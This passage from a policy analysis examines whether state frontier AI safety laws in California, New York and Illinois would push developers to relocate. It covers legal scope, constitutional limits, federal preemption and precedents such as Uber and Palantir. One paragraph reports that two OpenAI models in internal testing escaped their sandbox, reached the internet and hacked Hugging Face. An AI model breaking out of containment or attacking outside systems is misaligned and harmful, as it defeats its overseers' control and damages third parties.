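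The main difference from film is that scientists relocate slowly. A producer chooses a location for each project, so a subsidy can redirect most of a year's undecided projects at once. Scientists have homes, colleagues and often families where they work, so a tax change affects only the few who were already close to moving. But the losses accumulate for as long as the tax gap lasts, and a state might not notice them for years. Moretti and Wilson also note that California attracted scientists throughout the period despite relatively high taxes, because Silicon Valley and San Diego's biotechnology cluster were already there.

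Some states tax multistate companies based only on their sales in the state, so employing more scientists there doesn't increase their tax. In those states, corporate taxes had no effect on where star scientists moved. Companies moved scientists only when doing so lowered their tax bill, which supports the view that the effect of an AI law depends on its legal trigger.

Neither study measured the effect of a safety rule. Taxes and credits, like film incentives, depend on how much a company does in a state, but the cost of a safety framework or an audit hardly depends on that. The estimates therefore probably overstate how much research a disclosure law would move, at least among companies that plan to keep some presence in the state.

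### New companies and established laboratories

A start-up can choose where to begin without moving anyone, and AI start-ups are much more spread out than AI funding. The Bay Area received 60 percent of the funding in 2025 but only 22 percent of the deals, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*, so its average deal was about five times the size of the average deal elsewhere. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) describes the same pattern within the United States, where funding is concentrated in a few centres while start-ups have spread more widely across the country.

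The youngest companies may be spreading fastest. Carta makes software that companies use to manage their shares, and its *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* tracks the first money that start-ups raise, usually before they have much of a product. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Austin rose from sixth to third among American cities and San Diego rose from thirteenth to sixth. San Diego's start-ups raised only $60.1 million, so a few deals can change a city's rank. The rankings cover all industries, not only AI. Dowd (2026) reported in *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* that Bay Area start-ups on Carta raised 41.3 percent of the national total in 2025.

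Most of these young companies are too small for the state laws to apply to them. The companies freest to choose a location therefore mostly have no legal duties to avoid by moving. The few companies with such duties already employ large research staffs in the places they would be leaving.

The exception is a new company that expects to become a frontier developer. Its founders could open in Austin and never have to move. But they would need people who had already trained very large models and investors willing to spend billions, and both are concentrated in the Bay Area. They might also give little weight to a law that would not apply to them for years. If a state rule does change where frontier work happens, it will probably do so first through founders' choices about where to open. Those choices are hard to detect, because counts of departures leave out laboratories that never opened in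 California.

### Leaving the country

Film producers who left California often left the United States too. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that frontier developers probably could not leave the country.

To become independent of the US government, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and trained models abroad. Redwood argues that the president could stop this with two powers that need no new vote in Congress. The first is export control, which already covers advanced chips and applies when a company moves its own chips abroad, even if it sells nothing. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The government could use it to freeze the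 company's funds or stop the transfer of its models.

Redwood thinks a company that abandoned its American assets and started again abroad would lose its competitive position, because most of the computing that leading developers use is probably in the United States and the US government could press foreign chip-makers not to supply a replacement. It concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to move abroad to bargain against regulation.

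The legal powers exist, but the conclusion also depends on a president using them against an American company, possibly one moving to an allied country. Redwood expects the political reaction to make this likely, and compares the departure to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. That seems reasonable for a whole company that tried to leave at once, but it is less convincing for gradual expansion abroad, since one of the five largest AI data centres is already in Malaysia.

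Both powers concern dealings with foreign countries, so neither would stop a developer from moving from San Francisco to Austin. The company would not be exporting its chips, and its staff, models and bank accounts would remain under American jurisdiction.

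## Whether moving takes a developer out of a state's reach

A film credit depends on where a production spends its money, so when a producer moves a shoot from Los Angeles to Atlanta, Georgia pays the credit instead of California. An AI law may depend on something a move doesn't change, such as who uses the product. A developer could then move its headquarters, engineers and computers to Texas and still owe California the same reports.

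Senator Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed in 2024 about whether SB 1047 was a law of that kind, and the veto left the question undecided. The three laws enacted since then give a firmer basis for an answer. New York's legislature specified what connects a developer to the state, Illinois's did so for only one duty, and California's barely did so.

### The legal trigger in each text

SB 1047's definition of a developer did not mention California. Its rules for operators of large computing clusters, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), had no geographical limit either, so they could have covered a data centre in Abilene, Texas, as well as one in San Jose. Operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut that training down. The bill defined a large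 cluster partly by its speed, at least 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to pass the 10^26-operation threshold in about twelve days.

Under the bill, courts would also have had to disregard affiliated companies' corporate structure if the companies had chosen it "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". A San Francisco developer would therefore have gained little by having a Texas subsidiary do the training. The three enacted laws have no such rule, but because they count affiliates' revenue, a new subsidiary of a rich company counts as a large developer from the start.

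The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in San Francisco in 2025 remains a frontier developer after it moves. No clause requires the training, the company or its customers to be in California. The closest provisions to a geographical test are those for whistleblowers, which let an employee seek an injunction in any Californian county where the violation allegedly happened, or where the person "resides or transacts business".

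The New York State Senate's text limits the whole act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, so coverage depends on where those activities happen, not on the company's address. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use. Any one of the three activities is enough, so a developer would have to stop all three in New York to escape the act.

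The Illinois General Assembly used almost the same words, but only for the yearly disclosure statement, which a large developer must file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in Illinois. The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports contain no such limit. Read literally, they would require a company with no staff, computers or customers in Illinois to hire an auditor every year, even though it would not have to file the less demanding disclosure statement. The legislature can hardly have intended that, and a court would probably read the same limit into every section.

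| Law | What the trigger depends on | A company that trains in Texas and sells in the state | A company that trains in Texas and sells nothing in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training a covered model, anywhere | Within the wording, though opponents disputed this | Within the wording, but California would have had little claim to it |
| SB 53 (California) | Having trained a frontier model, anywhere | Covered | Within the wording, but open to challenge |
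| RAISE Act (New York) | Developing, deploying or operating the model in New York | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Activity in Illinois for the disclosure statement, no stated place for other duties | Covered | No disclosure statement, and other duties open to challenge |

### A Texas company with Californian customers

A hypothetical company has its headquarters, engineers and computers in Texas and has never had an office in California. It trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations for $200 million, has $2 billion in yearly revenue and sells subscriptions to Californians.

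Under SB 1047, the answer might have differed by duty. The company would have had to put safeguards in place before making the model available for commercial or public use, and selling subscriptions in Los Angeles is clearly commercial use in California. But it would also have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began, when all the work would have been in Texas and the model would have had no customers. A court could have agreed with Wiener about the release duties and enforced them, but agreed with Andreessen Horowitz about the training duties and refused to enforce them.

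SB 53 does not require developers to do anything before they start training. The Texas company fits the definition, so it must file the same reports with California as a San Francisco company.

It is less clear whether California can regulate a model that the company uses only internally. Suppose its engineers in Austin write code with a newer model that nobody outside the company can access. SB 53 still requires the company to send California regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. The company could reasonably argue that the state cannot require these summaries, because no Californian has used the model. This matters because a developer's most capable model is often one that it has not yet released.

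New York's act doesn't apply to the company while it sells only to Californians. When it accepts its first subscriber in New York, the act covers the model it sells there. The act doesn't cover its unreleased model unless someone develops or operates that model in New York, for example in a Manhattan office. A developer could therefore take its unreleased models out of New York's reach by closing that office, even if it kept every customer in the state. This exemption is narrow, and New York's clause creates it more clearly than California's law, which doesn't address the point.

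In Illinois, the first customer would bring the company under every part of the act, including the audit.

A San Francisco developer that moved to Austin and kept its customers would be in the same position as this Texas company. Its reports on released models would stay the same. It might gain an argument about unreleased ones, and it might also have fewer legal duties to its own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents when they report a danger, and those protections are part of California's Labor Code. It's unclear from the text whether someone who works in Austin could rely on them, but state employment law usually applies where the employee works. A move may therefore affect safety staff more than it affects what the public learns.

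To be more certain of leaving California's reach, the company would also have to give up its Californian customers. The 39 million Californians Josephson cites are about 11 or 12 percent of the US population. A developer with $10 billion of American sales, spread evenly by population, would lose more than $1.1 billion in sales a year, far more than it would spend complying with a law that costs $2 million a year.

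### What the Constitution allows a state to demand

Even a clearly worded state law can violate the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this power that states may not obstruct that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This inferred limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, bars a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, it also bars a law whose burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

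The three AI laws treat developers alike wherever they are based, so a challenger would have to argue that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily or reach beyond the state's borders. The leading case on both arguments is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them 5 to 4.

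All nine justices rejected the farmers' main argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. Many ordinary state laws do this. An Iowa farmer who doesn't want to follow California's rule can sell elsewhere.

The justices divided over the farmers' other argument, that the measure's costs outweighed its benefits. Six thought courts could still weigh burdens against benefits in a case like this. Five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of those five, Justice Barrett, voted against the farmers because she thought a court could not weigh money against a moral interest in the treatment of animals. A challenger to a law with more comparable costs and benefits might get her vote. An AI safety law aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which are easier to compare with compliance costs than animal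 suffering is, though nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths a disclosure rule prevents.

The Court also left room to strike down a law that reaches transactions with no connection to the state. It distinguished Proposition 12, which covers only sales in California, from an Illinois law, considered in a 1982 case, that regulated share sales between people outside Illinois.

Training a model in Texas and selling it in California is like raising pigs in Iowa and selling the pork in California. *Ross* suggests that a state can usually make a duty a condition of selling to its residents, even when the work happens elsewhere. If California imposed a duty on a company that trains in Texas and sells nothing in California, the situation would look more like the share sales. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's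 act has a scope clause that California's law lacks, and that the clause could help protect the act from this kind of challenge.

California's omission is a weakness, but probably a small one. SB 53 has a severability clause, so if a court rejects one application of the law, the rest survives. A successful challenge by a Texas company with no Californian customers might exempt only that company. It would not help a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling in California.

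The burden argument would also be hard to win against a disclosure law. The California Legislature and New York State Senate texts both include a finding that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can't easily argue that a law burdens it heavily if it was already doing most of what the law requires. SB 1047 would have been more vulnerable to the argument because it set rules for what developers must do before training. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole country, so such rules affect the product that people in every state receive much more than a rule about what to publish on release would.

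*Ross* doesn't resolve the argument Andreessen Horowitz made in 2024, which concerned how courts interpret a statute with no geographical clause. A court can decide that a legislature meant its law to apply only within the state, even when the Constitution would have allowed it to reach further. The legislature's instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally counts somewhat against reading it that way, as does the fact that sales to Californians take place in California.

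### Following the strictest state everywhere

A company that can't escape a rule by moving may still follow it only where it has to. If it follows the rule everywhere instead, economists and lawyers call this the California effect. The political scientist David Vogel introduced the term in 1995, with car emissions as his main example. Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country in 1970 and raised the national standard to California's in 1990. It also let other states choose between the national limits and California's. Twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer limits in 1994.

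That was a legal version of the effect, in which other governments copied the rule. In the commercial version, companies apply the rule elsewhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. Since 1986, California has required warnings on products containing certain harmful chemicals, and manufacturers often print them on goods sold in every state.

In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Josephson asked which AI rules would spread commercially. He took five conditions from *The Brussels Effect*, legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2020 book on the influence of European regulation. The last column of the table applies them to the state laws passed since his paper.

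| Condition | Why it matters | How the state AI laws fare |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving a large market costs more than complying | Strong for California, and stronger with New York and Illinois added |
| Regulatory capacity | The state has to detect violations and punish them | Uncertain, because the laws are new and rely heavily on developers' own reports |
| Preference for strict standards | Somebody has to pass the rule | Met in three states |
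| Inelastic target | Nobody can escape by moving the regulated thing | Strong for released models, weaker for unreleased ones |
| Non-divisibility | One version for everyone is cheaper than two | Strong for a published framework or a company-wide audit |

Josephson then estimated the chance that each of three kinds of rule would spread. The percentages are his own judgements, reached by going through the conditions one by one.

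He put the chance at about 80 percent for a rule that required safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Developers collect text from the whole internet, and most of it isn't labeled with where the writer lives, so moving the work to Nevada would not remove Californians from the data. Data is also used early in building a model, so a developer that wanted a separate version for other states would have to pay for most of the training twice.

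He put the chance at about 20 percent for a rule triggered by the amount of computing used in training, the approach that all three states later took. He thought developers could not escape such a rule by moving if it applied to models from everywhere. A rule covering only models built or trained in California would be easy to evade, since Google and Meta listed no data centres there and could send the work to neighbouring states. Politics lowered his estimate, because he had searched for about an hour and found no serious public discussion of limits based on model size. He also lowered it because developers could easily make a second version. They save copies of a model at intervals during training, and could sell Californians an earlier, less-trained copy that fell below the threshold.

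Whether a developer can avoid a state's rules by offering a less-trained copy of its model depends on what triggers the state's law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and offers some customers a copy saved before it reached 10^26. That copy has had less than a fifth of the training, and customers who compared it with the full model would notice the difference. In California the developer would gain little, because SB 53 applies to a company that has trained a frontier model, so the developer would still have to maintain a framework for the full version. In New York the approach could work, since the act covers only frontier models present in the state and the copy isn't one. But the developer would be selling New Yorkers a much worse product to avoid writing documents it already has to write for California.

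Josephson's third case was a set of rules like the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI and was still a proposal when he wrote. He gave this about an 80 percent chance, relying mainly on work by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who expected parts of the act to spread to other countries, with some exceptions. A company that must tell customers they are talking to a chatbot can add a line to its website only in the places that require it. Other high-risk uses, such as university admissions and border control, already differ between institutions or countries, so a rule in one place has little influence on others.

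SB 53 affects people outside California even though, like the chatbot example, it is mostly about disclosure. It requires developers to publish on their websites how they manage risk, so people in Texas can read it as easily as Californians can. A developer also can't maintain separate security practices for Californians when everyone uses the same model.

Lawyers who advise developers have reached a similar view. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models both in those states and across the country. States are also adopting similar laws. According to the full title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments aligned New York's law more closely with California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate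 Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on both.

Illinois copied California's law and went further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes July 2025 committee amendments that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give the new auditing trade time to grow. The enacted version of SB 53 has no audit requirement. Illinois adopted one that starts in 2028, two years earlier than California had considered. A developer that sells in all three states is now subject to the Illinois audit requirement wherever its offices are, so moving out of California would not free it from the strictest of the duties.

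A state's power to do this is still limited, because a company would withdraw its products if a rule cost it more than the state's market was worth. None of the three laws comes close to costing the largest developers that much.

### Federal override

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on interstate trade. If it replaced state AI safety rules with a single national set, a developer would gain nothing under AI law by moving from California to Texas.

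In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to restrain state AI laws. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem, and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states that had them. In a separate policy framework, his administration urged Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with its approach.

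An executive order doesn't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. *Ross* made the constitutional argument harder in 2023. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money from one. A bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives had drawn heavy criticism from leading members of both parties.

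As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the three laws, and the order doesn't seem to have discouraged other states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-privacy non-profit, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. Each state that adopts such a law leaves developers one less place to move to, but most of the new bills cover chatbots, children and employment rather than frontier developers.

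The possibility that Congress will override a state law also makes moving a worse investment. In the earlier example, a developer paid $25 million to move 500 engineers and saved $2 million a year by avoiding a law that applied only to companies with an office in California. If Congress overrode that law after three years, the move would have saved only $6 million.

The state laws already defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three laws let developers report incidents under a federal system if the state accepts it as equivalent. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law required independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in force unless Congress expressly overrode it.

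Depending on its wording, a federal override could create the incentive to move that opponents of state laws have warned about. If Congress barred states from regulating developers based elsewhere but let each state regulate those within its borders, a San Francisco company could escape California's rules by moving to Austin and still keep all its Californian customers. The current laws mostly prevent this.

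## What companies have done when a state or region set strict rules

A developer that moves out of California, New York or Illinois but keeps its customers there also keeps most of its duties under those states' frontier AI laws. It could still leave in protest, or it could bargain for a weaker rule, sue the state, move only the activity the rule covers, or withhold a product. Companies facing strict rules have tried all of these, but no frontier developer is known to have said that it left a state because of an AI safety law. The closest case is Palantir, a data analysis company that left Colorado in February 2026 after warning investors about a different kind of AI law.

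### OpenAI's promise to stay

Four weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI agreed in writing to keep its headquarters in California. The agreement came out of a separate matter, OpenAI's plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A non-profit controls OpenAI, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected to the plan.

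In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to base both the non-profit and the new corporation in California. The non-profit must give him 21 days' notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of the state. The directors' duties under Delaware law override OpenAI's promise, which covers only the headquarters. The preamble includes OpenAI's plan to keep hiring Californians but sets no target.

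OpenAI had earlier hinted that it might leave. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the company spent months presenting itself as the economic heart of the state, a "subtle hint" that jobs and capital could go. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then reportedly told Bonta that he wanted to stay, and that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. OpenAI got its approval after withdrawing the threat, unlike the producers of *House of Cards*, who got their money after threatening to leave Maryland.

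The memorandum credits OpenAI's growth "in large part" to its home in California and the talent there. OpenAI was seeking a Californian official's consent, so it had good reason to sign this. Still, by signing, it endorsed the defenders' argument about agglomeration, after warning in 2024 that engineers would leave.

### From fighting state laws to negotiating them

The warnings continued after SB 53 took effect. In January 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce said that overly restrictive rules on minors' use of chatbots could "easily push the AI industry out of California", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026). Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a non-profit that wants AI safeguards, called the threat to leave "the ace up their sleeves" and said that companies "play that card a lot". The threat worries legislators because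 the state's fiscal analysts estimate that AI-driven income tax withheld by companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet comes to about $10 billion a year, roughly 3 percent of the state budget.

Companies meanwhile spent money on California politics, which would make little sense if they were about to leave. Meta put $20 million into a political committee focused on AI in the state, and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots to compete with one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

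OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. In late July 2026 two models it was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, but the company disclosed it voluntarily. On August 21 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

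OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and was the first major laboratory to call for changes to it. Its motives were probably mixed, since it had just suffered an embarrassing failure and a legal duty would also bind its competitors. But California's authority is weakest over unreleased models, and a company planning to escape the state's rules would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to close that gap.

The next negotiation was over a law with more legal risk. On September 10 Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, verify ages and offer parental controls. It also makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content and manipulation that isolates users from family and friends.

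Opponents of SB 1047 expected its liability provisions, among other features, to drive developers away. For Adam's Law, OpenAI worked with the bill's authors and supported the result, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. A year earlier it had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed such laws. Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks. Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18, so it stayed outside the law without relocating.

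### Where the developers took office space

Leases are better evidence than letters to legislators because companies pay for them. In July 2026 Anthropic rented all 16 storeys of a Manhattan building, replacing 15,000 square feet of office space with 466,000, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人* that the company planned to double its New York staff to 1,000 within the year, and the New York office was already its largest outside San Francisco.

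Anthropic signed this lease after New York finished amending the RAISE Act. It could have kept its unreleased models outside the act by having no researchers in New York. Instead, it chose to have many more employees there, although not all of them will work on unreleased models.

Two further expansions followed:

- In September Anthropic announced that it would expand in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as Petersen reported in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (2026). Massachusetts legislators had a frontier AI bill of their own under consideration.
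- In October it was reportedly considering a 100,000-square-foot building in San Francisco for a research laboratory, about two miles from its headquarters, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *Anthropic傳擴大發展 租用米慎區工業建築* (2026).

Smaller AI companies were also taking space in the city. The Real Deal's *SF’s great AI lease-up continues with latest firm growing nearly sixfold* (2026) reports that LangChain, which makes software tools for building AI products, rented 70,000 square feet one year after moving into an 11,800-square-foot space.

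These leases rule out a rapid mass departure of developers. They are weaker evidence about developers that dislike regulation, because Anthropic had cautiously favoured SB 1047 in 2024.

The closest any frontier developer came to changing its legal home was the merger of Elon Musk's xAI into SpaceX in early 2026. SpaceX had moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2024, before SB 53 existed, and Musk said the reason for the merger was plans for data centres in orbit.

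### Palantir and the Colorado AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and healthcare, not with catastrophes. It had no computing threshold, so it applied to many more companies than SB 53.

On February 17, 2026, Palantir announced in a one-sentence post that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Opponents of Colorado's AI law blamed it for the move, and they had some evidence. Palantir listed the law as a concern in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, according to The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026), and wrote in the later one that complying with such obligations could be "difficult, onerous, and costly". An opinion piece from Complete Colorado (2026) emphasises that the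 company compared the law to the European Union's AI Act.

But Palantir never said it left because of the law. Companies list many possible risks in their annual reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Palantir had already listed this one a year before it moved. Rocky Mountain Voice notes that Palantir announced the move without a detailed explanation, weeks after protests outside its Denver office. Florida's lack of a personal income tax is another possible reason. And the Colorado act covered developers "doing business in this state", so moving its headquarters to Miami would not have exempted Palantir while it still served customers in Colorado. The law may have contributed to the move, but there is no way to tell how much.

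Other companies in the state also threatened to leave. Blake Scholl, the chief executive of the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic, told the Wall Street Journal "We might leave" and said North Carolina and Texas would love to have his company, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). He was complaining about regulatory delays in general. A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies whose jobs Colorado had lost since 2019, including companies that considered the state but never came. Governor Jared Polis replied that far more companies were arriving than leaving.

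xAI took a different course. On April 9 it sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and the US Justice Department joined the suit later that month. A company that could avoid the act by having its head office elsewhere would have had little reason to sue. Enforcement stopped before any court ruled on the merits, because a replacement bill was already likely.

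Polis signed that replacement on May 14, less than seven weeks before the original act was due to take effect. According to DLA Piper (2026), the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, leaving that to existing anti-discrimination laws, and applies only to automated tools used in consequential decisions. Companies also no longer have to carry out yearly impact assessments. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado narrows its AI law but the FTC says that's not enough* (2026) also describes federal pressure on the negotiations, so the threats to leave were only one of several influences. Even so, the companies that threatened to leave got much of what they wanted, and most of them did not leave.

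### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber moved its self-driving cars out of California within days of launching them there, to avoid a safety rule. On December 14, 2016, it began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an engineer at the wheel. California required a $150 permit for such tests, and permit holders had to report crashes and the times when a human had to take over. Twenty companies already had one. Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars needed constant human supervision and so did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle.

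A week later California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of the 16 cars. The next day Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had imposed few conditions on testing and publicly welcomed them.

The rule applied to driving on California roads, so Uber no longer had to comply once it took the cars off those roads. The cars could also be moved by truck, while Uber's headquarters and engineers stayed in San Francisco. A film shoot can likewise move without the company relocating, and so can an AI training run if the law applies only to computers in the state.

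Uber left over a $150 permit, so low compliance costs may not be enough to keep a company in place. It seems to have objected to the reporting requirements and the state's authority over its cars, not the fee. But it got a permit in March 2017 and put a few cars back on San Francisco's streets.

In March 2018 one of the Arizona cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's tests, and the company closed its Arizona operation two months later. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the car's inattentive operator, but it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes. California's permit might not have prevented the death, but moving the tests to Arizona shifted their risks to a state with less oversight.

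California did not lose the self-driving industry. In March 2024 its utilities regulator allowed Waymo, which Alphabet owns, to expand in the Bay Area and around Los Angeles and to use freeways. The Reason column *California's Regulations Might Steer Self-Driving Innovations to Other States* reports that approval but warns that stricter local rules could still drive the work away.

### Products withheld from a state or region

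Other companies have withheld a product instead of moving, and the best-known American example is in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans or fingerprints, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. A feature that scanned a million faces without proper consent could therefore cost a company at least $1 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the act.

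Several companies decided a face-scanning feature was not worth that risk. In 2018 Google left Illinois out when it launched a feature that matched users' selfies to paintings, and Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises faces. In 2022 Meta switched off some of its camera effects in Illinois and in Texas, which has its own biometric law. All three companies kept selling their other products in Illinois.

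In the European Union, developers have more often delayed AI products than cancelled them.

| Product | First offered in the US | Offered in the EU | Rule or regulator involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulator in Ireland |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy regulator in Ireland |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Around the start of April 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

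Regulation did not cause all of each delay, since companies often launch in American English and add languages later. None of these rules was an AI safety law. But the delays show that a large developer will make a region of some 450 million people wait for months when it considers the legal risk high enough.

On March 31, 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the activity of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, partly because more people used tools to get around the block.

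Pornographic websites have withdrawn more completely. Louisiana began requiring them to verify visitors' ages in January 2023. Pornhub complied and said its traffic there fell by about 80 percent. When other states passed similar laws, beginning with Utah that spring, it blocked their residents instead. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states that had such laws with those in a weighted mix of states that had none. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large rival that had not complied rose by 48 percent. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24 percent.

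Pornhub withdrew because it would have lost most of its visitors in those states anyway if it had complied. SB 53 has no comparable effect on a developer's sales. It also doesn't give users the right to sue that made Illinois's biometric law so expensive. No developer is known to have withheld a frontier model from California because of SB 53.

### Departures over taxes and other grievances

Many technology companies and investors left California in these years, and opponents of AI rules often cite their departures as a warning. Mossdorf's *Strict Laws and Wealth Tax* describes the circumstances of the best-known moves.

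| Who moved | Where and when | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Austin, 2020 | Flexible working made a large Californian headquarters unnecessary |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Houston, 2020 | Property prices and recruitment |
| Palantir | Denver, 2020 | Disagreement with Silicon Valley's values |
| Tesla | Austin, 2021 | A dispute over closing its factory during the pandemic |
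| SpaceX and X | Texas, 2024 | Regulation, and a state law on what schools tell parents about pupils |
| Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment company | Miami, around the start of 2026 | The proposed billionaire tax |

None of them named an AI safety law. Mossdorf also found that only a few companies had left Silicon Valley completely. The usual pattern was to put the headquarters in a low-tax state and keep offices where the skilled workers were.

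The billionaire tax is the main thing to separate from AI rules when explaining departures from California. A health workers' union proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund healthcare. It would have applied to billionaires who were state residents on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. A count of wealthy people or their companies leaving California around that date therefore can't show an effect of SB 53 unless it accounts for the tax.

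The tax gave people a much stronger reason to move. Someone with $1 billion would have owed up to $50 million, fifty times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation, and could have avoided all of it by becoming a resident of Florida in time. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, moved several of their companies to Nevada and Florida, including those that managed their yachts, but they did not move Google. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said that he had chosen to live in Silicon Valley and would pay whatever taxes the state levied.

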